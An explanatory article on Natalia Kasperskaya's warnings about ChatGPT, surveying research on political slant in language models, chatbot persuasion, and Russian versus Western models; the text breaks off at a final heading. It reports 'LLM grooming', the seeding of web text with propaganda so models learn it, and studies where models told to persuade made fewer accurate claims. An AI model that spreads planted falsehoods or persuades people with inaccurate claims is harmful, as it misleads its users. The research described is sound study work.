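# Natalia Kasperskaya's warnings about ChatGPT and other foreign language models

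## Who Natalia Kasperskaya is and what she has said about foreign AI

Natalia Kasperskaya (also spelled Natalya) is a Russian software entrepreneur who heads the data-protection company InfoWatch. In the Russian debate on artificial intelligence, she is known mainly for warning that ChatGPT and other Western chatbots carry foreign values, that foreign states could use them to influence Russians, and that Russia therefore needs its own models, trained on Russian texts. ChatGPT is a service that the American company OpenAI built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text.

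Kasperskaya was born in Moscow in 1966 and studied applied mathematics. In 1997 she founded the antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab with Eugene Kaspersky, then her husband, and she ran it for ten years. She sold her last shares in 2011 and has no connection with the firm today, though people still sometimes link her to its troubles abroad. After the divorce she took control of a small unit that Kaspersky Lab regarded as a sideline. According to IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026), that unit grew into InfoWatch, which has over 600 employees and more than 3,000 customers, many of them state agencies and public-sector companies. InfoWatch's revenue rose by more than half in 2024, to 3.9 billion roubles (about $53 million). She also chairs the board of Domestic Software, an association of over 300 Russian software firms, and sits on a Digital Ministry working group on information security and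 AI.

These posts give her a commercial interest in the subject. InfoWatch sells leak-prevention software. *Место технологий GPT в ИБ-решениях*, a presentation by the company's innovation director, Арефьев, describes how such software monitors a company's communication channels, intercepts and labels what employees send, flags suspicious incidents and stops confidential material from getting out. Employees who paste documents into a foreign chatbot create another channel to monitor. InfoWatch has also built a language-model chat into its own product, and Kasperskaya has invested in Nanosemantics, a Russian chatbot developer that she co-owned with her second husband, Igor Ashmanov. The members of Domestic Software benefit whenever the state favors Russian programs over foreign ones.

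Kasperskaya wrote on Telegram that she had "always sincerely considered" herself "pro-government and a patriot", and she attends Kremlin meetings open only to a select group of entrepreneurs. IntelliNews credits her with helping to save the software industry's tax privileges in the mid-2010s and, more recently, with persuading the government not to raise value added tax on the industry. She and Ashmanov have supported a "sovereign internet", a Russian network that would be separate from the global one and give access only to selected sites.

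Yet in 2026 she quarrelled publicly with the authorities over restrictions of this kind. When outages hit Russian users and businesses in early April, she accused the communications regulator Roskomnadzor of bringing half of the country's internet services to a standstill in its campaign against VPNs, which people use to reach blocked sites. She soon apologised for "hasty conclusions", explaining that the regulator's head had traced the disruption to the state bank Sberbank. In May the news outlet The Bell reported that she had complained about the blocking to the security service, the FSB; she denied that any meeting took place. She also warned on Telegram that "ill-considered digital pressure provokes natural digital resistance", adding that she was not a leader of any such resistance. She is loyal to the state and has a commercial interest in the subject, but she will contradict the state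 when its policy hurts her industry. Her position is a reason to check her claims carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a language model carries values, which researchers can measure.

### How developers make a language model

Much of the argument over her warning is about where in a model values could be stored, and following it requires knowing how developers build one. Кудрявцев (2025), in *Основы практического применения больших языковых моделей (LLM) в научно-технической деятельности*, a talk at a Moscow State University seminar, defined a language model as a statistical model, trained on huge volumes of text, that can predict the next word in a sequence. Strictly, it predicts the next token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token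 that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. After a vast number of such corrections, the weights hold the statistical patterns of the training data.

The patterns include opinions. If most texts about a war call it an invasion and only a few call it a special operation, a model trained on them will tend to write "invasion", though nobody at the company chose this. A measurable tendency like this is a slant, whether or not anyone intended it. Байша and Трофимов (2026), in *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ*, similarly describe how a model trained on Western media could come to reproduce a Western view of world events.

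A model fresh from this training continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, a process called fine-tuning. In a talk at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, Губанов (2026) said that the step that aligns models' answers with users' requests dates from 2022 onward, the period of ChatGPT, and named its two usual parts. First, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. Then people rate or rank the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Whoever writes the examples and the rating rules decides what counts as a good answer to a question about religion or a disputed border. Герцен (2026), in *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, reported on a Russian study which found that models take on the cultural values of the people who train them, above all at this stage.

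Two more layers lie outside the weights, and the operator, the company that runs the service, can change both without retraining the model. It can place written instructions in front of every conversation, for example to stay neutral on elections. It can also add filters, separate programs that check the question or the answer and block or replace what breaks a rule. The service also usually picks each token partly by chance, according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different days.

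### Her statements, in order of date

Reports on Kasperskaya tend to run together three worries: leaks of confidential data, dependence on foreign technology, and information influence. If an official in a Russian ministry pastes a draft contract into ChatGPT, the text goes to a foreign company's servers, and confidential data may have leaked whatever the model answers. If the ministry comes to rely on the service, the company or the American government could cut it off. The official might also ask about the history of Ukraine and come away with a different opinion, which is information influence if a state or organisation arranged it on purpose. These worries need different remedies. Running a foreign model on the ministry's own computers would keep the contract inside the ministry, but it wouldn't change what the model says about Ukraine.

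Kasperskaya publicly discussed the risks of AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In October 2021 she spoke at a Moscow forum on AI ethics in support of a voluntary Russian code of conduct. TASS's *AI Code of Ethics will help eliminate risks* quotes her as saying, in a remark about AI in general, that the code's drafters meant "to remove some of these risks".

No original reports of Kasperskaya's words about ChatGPT have turned up from 2023 and 2024, when it came into wide use. The warning she is best known for therefore lacks a date, an occasion and an exact wording, so it can't be reliably quoted. It may well be hers, since it fits her views on the internet.

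Kasperskaya's earliest dated statement on ChatGPT is from 2025 and concerns the technology's prospects rather than its dangers. She was in Novosibirsk for the technology forum Technoprom-2025 and met students and staff at the university there to discuss subjects including Russia's technological sovereignty and large language models like ChatGPT. Novosibirsk State University's *Meeting with the president of the group of companies InfoWatch* (2025) gives her opinion that the technology was "greatly overrated" and would soon decline. She advised work on other kinds of AI, such as control systems for driverless vehicles and the processing of medical tests, in which the machine does routine work and makes recommendations but people make the decisions. Someone who expects ChatGPT to decline has less reason to fear it as an instrument of mass persuasion, though a product can be both overrated and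 harmful.

*Уязвимая защита* ("Vulnerable protection"), published in June 2026 in the business daily Kommersant's series on the future of banking, sets out Kasperskaya's view of the risks of biometrics and AI: more fraud, data leaks, and "hallucinations", the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. She says banks have the best defences in the economy, so attackers go through their customers and business partners. Her worry about leaks is a security concern that would apply to a Russian model as much as to an American one.

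A month later she criticised the Russian AI law. BFM.ru's *Касперская* (2026) reported her as saying on 8 July that it was unclear why anyone needed the law in its present form, since it no longer regulated risks.

By November she had turned to the economy. Lenta.ru's *В России предупредили о серьезных рисках для экономики из-за ИИ* (2026), citing the news agency TASS, reported on 5 November that she had called it an "alarming sign" that two people using AI had made close copies of Microsoft Office and Adobe programs in a day. The copies lacked some functions but were rather good. "What if we then have to close the software field altogether?" she asked. She thought it too early to speak of mass job losses, because AI companies had not shown a sound business model and perhaps never would.

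That last doubt is similar to what she had told the audience in Novosibirsk, but the rest is hard to reconcile with it. In 2025 she expected language models to decline, and a little over a year later she asked whether AI might put her entire industry out of business.

### The Vesti interview of November 2026

Kasperskaya's fullest dated remarks on what a language model is and whether it can hold values come from an interview with the state news service Vesti. Two Vesti journalists, Yulia Karymova and Alexei Petrov, published parts of the interview within minutes of each other on 28 November 2026, both without the questions.

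In Карымова (2026), *Касперская об ограничениях ИИ в РФ*, Kasperskaya explained that AI systems are mathematical models that can put together chains of words, images or program code. "They understand nothing, and the models have no values at all," she said. She compared them to a calculator, but added that a calculator is deterministic and always shows the digit the user presses, while AI is not deterministic and can generate texts of its own. She said people add special filters to make those texts meet some set of values, and that these filters "are made artificially, and they do not come from inside".

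She then turned to the question of restrictions and described AI as a stack of technologies. Processors, which come mainly from the Taiwanese company TSMC, are at the bottom. The computing cards, or GPUs, run on these, and the American firm Nvidia is the leading maker. Chinese firms have begun to make both, though she was unsure how good their processors are. The next layer is the software frameworks that carry out the calculations, and the model is at the top. American law forbids exporting the cards to Russia, so all those that arrive are "grey imports", goods that come in outside the maker's official channels. If the West wanted to deny Russia AI, she said, it could cut off these supplies or start tracking every card.

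The companion article, *Касперская о процессорах в России* (Петров, 2026), addresses the argument that Russia should make its own. Russian plants can produce processors with features down to 90 nanometres, many generations behind the chips that run large models. In her view, such processors suit military uses but not AI. Better ones require lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, a Dutch one, makes them. She saw potential to build such machines in the United States and China but not in Russia, which could "only look to China" for hardware. She was more optimistic about specialised software, as she had been in Novosibirsk, and praised the image-recognition firm VisionLabs and Russian work on industrial AI.

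In the interview, Kasperskaya treated the West as a threat because it is a supplier that might stop supplying Russia. She did not mention ChatGPT, Western values or attempts to influence Russians in the published text. Dependence is the only one of the three worries that she explained in detail, and she was referring to dependence on hardware, which leaves a Russian model as exposed as any other.

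Her account of values is partly right, because people do make filters that sit on top of the model. But the original training on text and later fine-tuning both change the model's weights, so a preference learned in either way is inside the model and continues to shape answers when every filter is off. She may have used "filters" loosely, for everything developers do to steer a model. That meaning would cover fine-tuning, but it would make "not from inside" wrong. Her warning about influence does not depend on whether a text predictor understands anything, since a newspaper can influence its readers without understanding anything.

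The interview refines the position in Kasperskaya's earlier statements with known dates. She had already wanted machines to recommend and people to decide, and a program that understands nothing suits that arrangement. The interview only partly supports the warning attributed to her. If a model's values are whatever people impose on it, then it matters a great deal who those people are, and in ChatGPT's case they work for an American company. That supports the worry about influence, although she did not draw the conclusion herself. But the interview weakens the call for Russian training data. If values came only from filters, a Russian operator could add Russian filters to any foreign model, and it would hardly matter which texts the model had learned from. To defend that call, she would have to grant that some of a model's values come from what it learned in training.

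## Whether foreign models carry values and can influence their users

The warning attributed to Kasperskaya rests on four premises:

1. A model's answers reflect its training data and fine-tuning.
2. In Western models, both of these favour Western views.
3. People who use such models move towards those views.
4. A government or company could steer this on purpose.

In her dated statements, Kasperskaya has made only part of the first claim, when she told Vesti that people add values to a model through filters. The rest is a reconstruction of what her warning must assume. Other Russians have made the case more fully. *Технологии искусственного интеллекта как основа обеспечения технологического суверенитета* (Панцерев, 2026) calls American models trained on Western texts an extremely convenient tool for exporting Western values, but offers no measurements. Vesti reported Vladimir Putin making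 a similar charge two days before her interview appeared.

Without the fourth premise, there would be slant but no information influence. However, an operator could steer even a perfectly balanced model by changing its instructions.

### How researchers measured the slant

Asking a model outright about its politics gives unreliable results, because the answer changes with the wording of the question. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's apparent opinion of the person on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that a model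 supported. They also tagged every person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, to average the ratings by position. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and three from Russia (GigaChat, YandexGPT and Vikhr).

The ratings differed by the region a model came from. Western models rated people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably than the other models did. Russian models gave relatively favourable ratings to people tagged with anti-imperialism and nationalisation and, somewhat contradictorily, to both friends and critics of the United States. The main pattern in the data, which explained 54.7% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism.

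On average across the models, descriptions were more critical of the West when the question was in Russian than when it was in another language. The Russian study that Герцен reported on found that the language of a question affects the answer more than the choice of model does. So a Russian who asks ChatGPT about politics in Russian may well get a less Western answer than an American who asks in English, which somewhat weakens Kasperskaya's warning.

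Western models also differ from one another. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. The model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was closer to Grok than to Gemini. On these results, the objection that Western chatbots promote progressive values was better supported for Google's model than for OpenAI's in late 2024.

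Buyl and colleagues measured only how far models differ from one another, and they refuse to call any of them biased because that would require a neutral reference point. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so a slant that affected the grading too could be partly hidden. The researchers couldn't identify the causes of the differences, since most developers publish too little about how they build their models. But they argue that the texts available in each language can't be the whole explanation, because models also differ by region, and that developers' choices must matter too. It remains unclear whether those choices were about which texts to include or how to fine-tune the models.

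The first two premises therefore hold in a modest form. Models reflect how and where they were made, and Western models give answers more favourable to recognisably Western values than Russian or Arabic models do.

### ChatGPT on Ukraine

The evidence above has little to do with the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, the subject on which the Russian government cares most what chatbots tell people. Baysha and Trofimov asked GPT-5, in the free version of ChatGPT, to act as a political consultant and explain the background to the conflict, including the role of Russia and the West in the Maidan protests of 2013–14 and the war in Donbas. They asked in English and examined the 958-word answer with two methods of discourse analysis. One traces which ideas a text links together and which it leaves out, and the other looks at how grammar hides who did what.

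Байша and Трофимов's best evidence is ChatGPT's choice of verbs. In its account, Russia "sought to keep Ukraine in its strategic orbit", while the West "supported the protesters' demands politically" and dealt with the opposition "diplomatically". This wording presents Russia as pursuing its own interests in Ukraine and the West as helping the country, although the European Union also had interests there. The answer linked the protests with the rule of law and the fight against corruption. It did not mention the radical nationalists among the protesters, the weapons some of them used, or the many Ukrainians who opposed the movement. Байша and Трофимов conclude that ChatGPT produced a black-and-white story that repeats the Western one.

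That goes further than the evidence supports. The passages they quote include acknowledgements that President Yanukovych's removal did not follow every constitutional procedure, that people in Donbas feared cultural marginalisation, and that Russia saw Ukraine's growing cooperation with NATO as an existential threat, all of which a black-and-white story would have left out. They also judge the answer against their own version of events, in which the Maidan ended in a coup and France and Germany never wanted the Minsk peace agreements to work, and much of that is disputed too. They analysed only one answer from one model to one prompt, and a second attempt might have mentioned the nationalists. They didn't ask anything in Russian, the language most Russians would use, or compare ChatGPT with a Russian or Chinese model. Their careful reading of one text is useful for showing what slant looks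 like in practice, but it can't show how common the slant is.

### When an unwelcome answer is accurate

Chayka and Sukhov (2023), in *Comparing Chatbots Trained In Different Languages*, did make a comparison, though a small one. They put ten questions to ChatGPT and to Sberbank's RuGPT-3, in Russian and in English. An answer got one point if it matched the position of the government in the model's home country, zero if it was neutral, and minus one if it contradicted that government. They published these scores but not the answers themselves. A few of the results, with the totals:

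| Question | ChatGPT, Russian | ChatGPT, English | RuGPT-3, Russian | RuGPT-3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who shot down the Malaysian airliner over Donbas in 2014? | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Who blew up the Nord Stream pipeline? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Have Western sanctions destroyed the Russian economy? | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for all ten questions | 8 | 8 | −2 | −3 |

Chayka and Sukhov conclude from the totals that ChatGPT follows its government's ideology almost completely. They also say that answers in a country's own language tend to be closer to its government's position, but their figures hardly support this, because ChatGPT scored the same in both languages and RuGPT-3's scores differed by only one point.

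The airliner is the most instructive case. The American model agreed with Washington, while RuGPT-3, built by Russia's largest state bank, contradicted Moscow, and the language made no difference. If agreement with a government proved ideology, RuGPT-3 would have to be considered anti-Russian. A simpler explanation is that the evidence about what happened is strong. In November 2022 a Dutch court found that a Buk missile, fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists, had brought the aircraft down. Russia rejects this finding, but a model that described the matter as entirely unresolved would be less accurate.

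On Nord Stream, by contrast, RuGPT-3's neutral answer was the accurate one, because in October 2023 no investigation had publicly established who blew up the pipeline. On sanctions, both models' answers seem to have been that the Russian economy had survived, which was true and also suited Moscow.

So we can learn little from a model's agreement with a government until we know what the evidence supports. Where the evidence settles a question, an answer that displeases the Kremlin may simply be correct. Slant is easier to see in word choice and omissions. Байша and Трофимов cite a Chinese researcher's complaint that ChatGPT wrote that people often call the events of 4 June 1989 in Beijing the "Tiananmen massacre". People do often use that name, but the researcher objected that the answer used the West's term without offering another. A reader can accept that criticism without doubting that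 the army killed people.

A fair test is whether a model uses the same word for the same conduct when the sides are reversed. Байша and Трофимов apply it when they ask why armed protesters in Kyiv became heroes in the Western account while armed protesters in Donbas became terrorists. Their objection to ChatGPT's word "separatist", which is that the rebels wanted a federal Ukraine, is weaker because the rebel leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk held referendums on independence in May 2014. We would learn far more about ChatGPT by applying this test to hundreds of matched pairs of events, in several languages, than we do from either of these studies.

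### Whether conversations change opinions

A slanted chatbot can do the kind of harm Kasperskaya's supporters fear only if it changes minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, with 76,977 British adults recruited between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

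In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than in the control group. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would raise the overall shift to 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

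Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, made the models less than one point more persuasive. Instructions to pack the conversation with factual claims helped much more, but also made the models less truthful. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, against 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to invent evidence brought no significant gain. The drop in accuracy matters for the Russian debate because someone checking a chatbot's facts would have a chance of noticing if its operator had tuned it to persuade.

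The experiment shows that a chatbot can change political opinions, but not that ChatGPT does so in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, whereas a student who asks ChatGPT about the Maidan gets a description that may lean one way. They also paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. The participants were British and discussed British political issues, and a Russian's view of the war in Ukraine may be harder to change than a Briton's view of housing policy.

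In two comparisons, some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than the message did, which implies that the message alone moved it by about seven points. Reading a short text is much closer to what most users do, but this one was also written to persuade, and an answer that is only slanted would presumably have less effect.

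Later work strengthens the evidence that models can persuade people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the finding from opinions to behaviour, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models beat skilled human persuaders in typed conversation. Neither result shows that a model with a slant influences its users when it has not been told to persuade them. Testing that would require giving people differently slanted assistants for months of ordinary use and comparing their opinions at the end. For now, the third premise is well supported for deliberate persuasion and only plausible for incidental persuasion.

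### Steering on purpose

An operator could certainly steer a model, even without owning a leading one. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model with open weights, which anybody can download and run, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A government with modest means could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. It would have difficulty getting people to use it, whereas an operator steering ChatGPT would benefit from ChatGPT's popularity.

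There is much less evidence that anyone has steered a Western model against Russia. The clearest example is in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how the developers of TildeOpen, a European model, removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They blocked sites under EU sanctions and filtered Russian-language texts by topic, because the model could otherwise learn one-sided material, including "content justifying military aggression against a sovereign nation". They shaped the model deliberately, based on a political judgement, and explained this publicly. They also write that, as far as they know, nobody had used such an approach before. If they are right, Western developers were not routinely filtering out the Russian point of view in this way, though this is hard to verify because companies seldom publish their filters.

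Fine-tuning offers another example. Байша and Трофимов cite Motoki, Neto and Rangel, who found that ChatGPT refused to draw pictures illustrating right-wing Americans' views on racial inequality and transgender people, on the grounds that they might spread stereotypes. The researchers suspected that OpenAI was blocking right-wing content. The company probably did make that choice, but it concerned American political disputes and had nothing to do with Russia.

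Neither example shows the American government telling OpenAI what Russians should read. Buyl and colleagues' results can't show it either, because a slant from the training texts could produce the same ratings as one that somebody ordered. The fourth premise is true as a statement about what is possible, but it lacks evidence as a description of what is happening to Russian users of ChatGPT.

The Russian scholar Bylevskiy made much the same point as early as 2023. *Culturological reconstruction of ChatGPT's socio-cultural threats and information security of Russian citizens* argued that talk of a psychological "superweapon" was hypothetical and overblown, and that it hid the risks people were already running. Samsung staff had pasted trade secrets into ChatGPT that spring. Attackers were using it to disguise malicious code, and a Russian who published its false statements could face prosecution.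 On this view, officials should worry less about being brainwashed by a chatbot than about colleagues uploading ministry documents to it.

Bylevskiy was still wary of ChatGPT. He thought OpenAI might make it more anti-Russian if relations between Russia and the United States got worse, and he backed warning labels, restrictions if those failed, and Russian models built around traditional values. His objection about priorities has held up well, but his account of the technology has not. He described ChatGPT as a censored library that stitches together stored fragments of text, which is not how a language model works. He also complained that it gave no links to its sources. Chatbots now often do, which has created a problem he did not foresee.

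### Russian influence on Western chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Don't ask ChatGPT* (Danshyna, 2025) cites the French agency Viginum's finding that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the sites. The network apparently aimed to reach AI systems more than human readers, by flooding the web with text that developers might collect for training. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

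In March 2025 the American company NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, published a test of whether chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network. According to Danshyna, its staff put 15 of these claims to ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33.55% of cases, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, one chatbot answered that people had criticised him there, although Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda sites as sources.

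If Western chatbots were reliable instruments of Western influence, they should have repeated these falsehoods less often. But the figure of one third is a share of answers about 15 falsehoods that NewsGuard chose because the network had promoted them, so it does not mean that a third of what ChatGPT says about Russia comes from the Kremlin. It also describes products as they were in early 2025, and such figures can date quickly. In the seven months between the two rounds of an earlier audit, *LLMs as information warriors* (2024), Google replaced the model behind its chatbot.

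Later research has also questioned the grooming explanation and attributes much of the effect to gaps in the available information. A chatbot with a search tool looks for pages on the user's question before it answers. For a well-known event it finds thousands, most of them from established outlets. For an obscure rumour, such as a ban that never happened, it may find only the sites that invented the rumour, because no serious newspaper saw a reason to deny it. The links in NewsGuard's test fit this account, since a chatbot that cites a page has probably just retrieved it rather than learned it in training. If this explanation is right, the remedy is better sources and better search, because retraining the model would not fill the gap.

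In August 2026 CNews' *ChatGPT блокирует российские аккаунты* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that accounts linked to Russia had also used ChatGPT more directly, to create a "fictitious expert community" and spread disinformation through it. The chatbot served as a writing tool, and the audience did not need to use it themselves. The four premises leave out this form of information influence because it works whatever values the model has.

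## Whether Russian models and Russian data would solve the problem

The remedy attributed to Kasperskaya is a Russian language model trained on Russian texts. No dated source quotes her asking for one, for a national collection of training texts, or for limits on foreign chatbots in government or schools. The published text of her Vesti interview contains none of these demands. She may well have made them, since they fit her support for a sovereign internet and the interests of the software association she chairs.

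Vladimir Putin made this demand in a speech on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a Moscow conference, as SecurityLab's *Суверенитет головного мозга* (2026) reports. He said that foreign models can impose alien values on millions of users without their noticing, and that Russia must set its own requirements for how its models behave. He wanted state bodies, scientific organisations and cultural institutions to digitise "reliable" data for training them. He also warned against excessive bans and did not ask for foreign models to be shut out. He said phones sold in Russia should offer a "choice window" where the owner picks a foreign or a Russian assistant.

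The advice to civil servants is stricter. *Безопасный ИИ в Республике Татарстан*, a presentation on AI security in Tatarstan, says that the federal security regulator FSTEC recommended in a letter of 31 July 2023 that they not use AI such as ChatGPT at work. Nothing connects this recommendation with Kasperskaya.

### What would have to be Russian

"A Russian model" can mean several things, because a chatbot has at least six parts that could be Russian or foreign.

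| Part | What changes if it is Russian | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The weights hold more Russian facts, phrases and opinions | There is still a slant, which depends on who chose the texts |
| Starting weights | The model inherits nothing from a foreign developer's training | Foreign texts in the data still have their effect |
| Fine-tuning | Russian raters and rules decide what a good answer is | Habits that the raters never test |
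| Operator | A company under Russian law writes the instructions and filters | The weights |
| Servers | Users' documents stay in the country | Every answer |
| Chips | A foreign government can't stop the supply | Every answer |

CNews reported in August 2026 that the government's criteria for a "national" model require the developer to be a Russian legal entity. This makes a Russian company responsible for the model, but the company can still train it on American texts or start from the weights of a Chinese model.

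The case for Russian models is easiest to make when it concerns where the servers are. *A new record for data leaks has been recorded in Russian companies due to AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports the security company Solar's finding that the volume of sensitive information flowing from Russian firms into public AI services grew 30-fold in 2025, and that 46% of the confidential files and instructions went through ChatGPT. Russian servers would keep those files out of American hands, but an employee who pastes a customer database into Sberbank's chatbot has still given it to another company. To keep its files in-house, a firm needs a model running on its own machines, which need not be Russian.

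### Where Russian models come from

*Искусственный интеллект в России* (Гохберг, Туровец and Вишневский, 2025) counts Russia among the few countries with large models of their own, and names Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YaLM. But the models that Russians call domestic have quite different origins.

Sberbank appears to have built GigaChat from scratch. *GigaChat Family* (Minkin, Baskov et al., 2025) lists one team for the initial training data, another for the training itself, and a person responsible for the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers who start from another model's weights usually keep its tokenizer, so these credits are good evidence, though not proof, that GigaChat was not a retrained foreign model.

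For YandexGPT 5, its early 2025 generation of models, Yandex trained the small Lite version from scratch but started the larger Pro version from Qwen, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. T-Bank, an online bank, built its T-Pro 2.0 on a later Qwen. Vikhr, one of the three Russian models in Buyl and colleagues' comparison, is a retrained version of Nemo, from the French company Mistral. Building on these models made sense because the initial training takes most of the computing, and Alibaba and Mistral had already paid for it.

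A Russian model built on a foreign one may keep some of the original's slant, because further training changes the weights only in response to the new texts. If a bank retrains Alibaba's Qwen on Russian customer letters, legal documents and mathematics, the model's Russian will improve. But few of those texts mention Taiwan or the French Revolution, so what it writes about them will probably change little. A developer can look for inherited opinions and train against them, but it would have to know which questions to ask, and Alibaba does not publish the texts it used.

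Even a model trained entirely in Russia does not satisfy everyone who wants Russian AI. The nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin calls GigaChat and its Russian rivals cloned versions of ChatGPT with a few restrictions added to please the authorities, and argues that there can be no Russian AI until Russians are clear about their own civilisational identity. Judging by GigaChat's credits, its weights were not cloned from ChatGPT, but his complaint is fairer when applied to what the model writes.

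### Who would choose the Russian texts

There is far less Russian text than English. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from, somewhat under half of the pages are in English and about 6% are in Russian. That is still more than for nearly any other language, and enough to make a model fluent. But a developer who used only Russian text would lose most of the world's scientific papers and much of its program code. The model would be weaker, and users who noticed would go back to foreign ones. Russian developers therefore have a strong reason to include English text, which would also bring English-language views into their models.

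Training text in a given language does seem to affect a model's answers in that language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) had three Western models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) evaluate twenty matched statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, producing 67,200 scores. Each model's answers leaned relatively more towards Russia in the official languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably and the government gives Ukraine less aid and fewer votes at the United Nations. It is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set that pattern by hand. The simplest explanation is that the models learned it from what people write in each language. If so, training on more Russian text would change the answers Russians get.

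Putin's plan to digitise archives and museum collections could do real good, because much of Russian local history, science and literature has never been online, and a model can't learn it from Common Crawl. But state museums and ministries would decide which texts are "reliable" enough for a national dataset. Since March 2022 Russian law has punished "discrediting" the armed forces and spreading "false information" about them, so these institutions won't pick texts that could lead to prosecution. I expect such a dataset would leave out the Dutch court's findings on the Malaysian airliner and most independent reporting on the war.

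The developers of the European model TildeOpen made the opposite selection when they removed Russian state media from their data. In both cases the model has only one side's account of a disputed event and will tend to repeat it as if nobody disputed it.

Good Russian data would not guarantee Russian output either. *Ontolytic Effects of AI* (Bylieva and Nordmann, 2025) reports that when someone typed the Russian words for "our great country" into Shedevrum, Yandex's image generator, it drew the American flag and the Statue of Liberty. The operator and the request were Russian, but the association between greatness and the United States apparently came from pictures and captions made elsewhere.

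### How Russian models answer political questions

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin told an international forum in 2024 that GigaChat and ChatGPT represent "fundamentally divergent worldviews", with a different understanding of good and evil. A group based mostly at Russian institutes, with one member from Sberbank's AI division, tested a similar claim and found the two models surprisingly alike.

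Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events from historical conflicts among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event they wrote a neutral description and two statements, one from each country's point of view. The model had to choose one statement, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong. They asked each question three times.

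GigaChat-Max evidently did not take a Soviet view of the Cold War, despite its Russian developer and Russian-speaking market. It chose the American view over the Soviet one in 64% of its answers, and over the Chinese one in 71%. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were 76% and 81%. Alibaba's Qwen was more even-handed between the United States and China than either, choosing the American view in 31% of answers and the Chinese in 21%.

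These percentages come from only 75 answers for the American–Soviet pair and 42 for the American–Chinese pair. The researchers took their events mainly from Wikipedia and drafted some of the statements with other language models, so the American statements may simply have been better written or more accurate.

When the researchers asked the models to be unbiased, the answers changed little. But when the question named the country behind each statement, GigaChat's preference for the American view over the Chinese fell from 71% to 14%, and it mostly answered that both were equally correct. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, GigaChat chose the Chinese view every time, and the other three models did so in more than nine answers out of ten. An operator can therefore make a chatbot much more patriotic with a one-sentence instruction, whatever texts the model learned from. This is the best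 evidence for Kasperskaya's view that people impose values from above, although GigaChat's preference before it received any instructions is evidence that some values come from inside the model.

Russian models differ more clearly from Western ones in what they decline to discuss. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 model versions about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused far more often than most other models when the question was in Russian. They refused most often about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the American president's son, YandexGPT replied that many sites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine.

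Both Russian models often refused in identical prewritten words, which suggests a separate filter that is not copied with the model's weights. Refusals that a model generates itself probably come from fine-tuning and are copied with the weights. Qwen generated such refusals more often than most models, and it refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. A Russian company that starts from a fine-tuned Qwen could therefore unintentionally inherit Alibaba's caution about Chinese politicians.

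Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, which a user is less likely to notice than a refusal. They counted an omission whenever a model left out an accusation or a credit that at least 80% of the models mentioned. YandexGPT had a high rate, but so did Anthropic's Claude, and both tended to write short answers. Since most of the models compared were Western, the method may also have counted some disagreement by Russian models as omission. The finding on refusals is more reliable, but it concerns models from late 2024. Western companies also filter answers. Google's Gemini, with its normal safety settings, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

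### One slant for another

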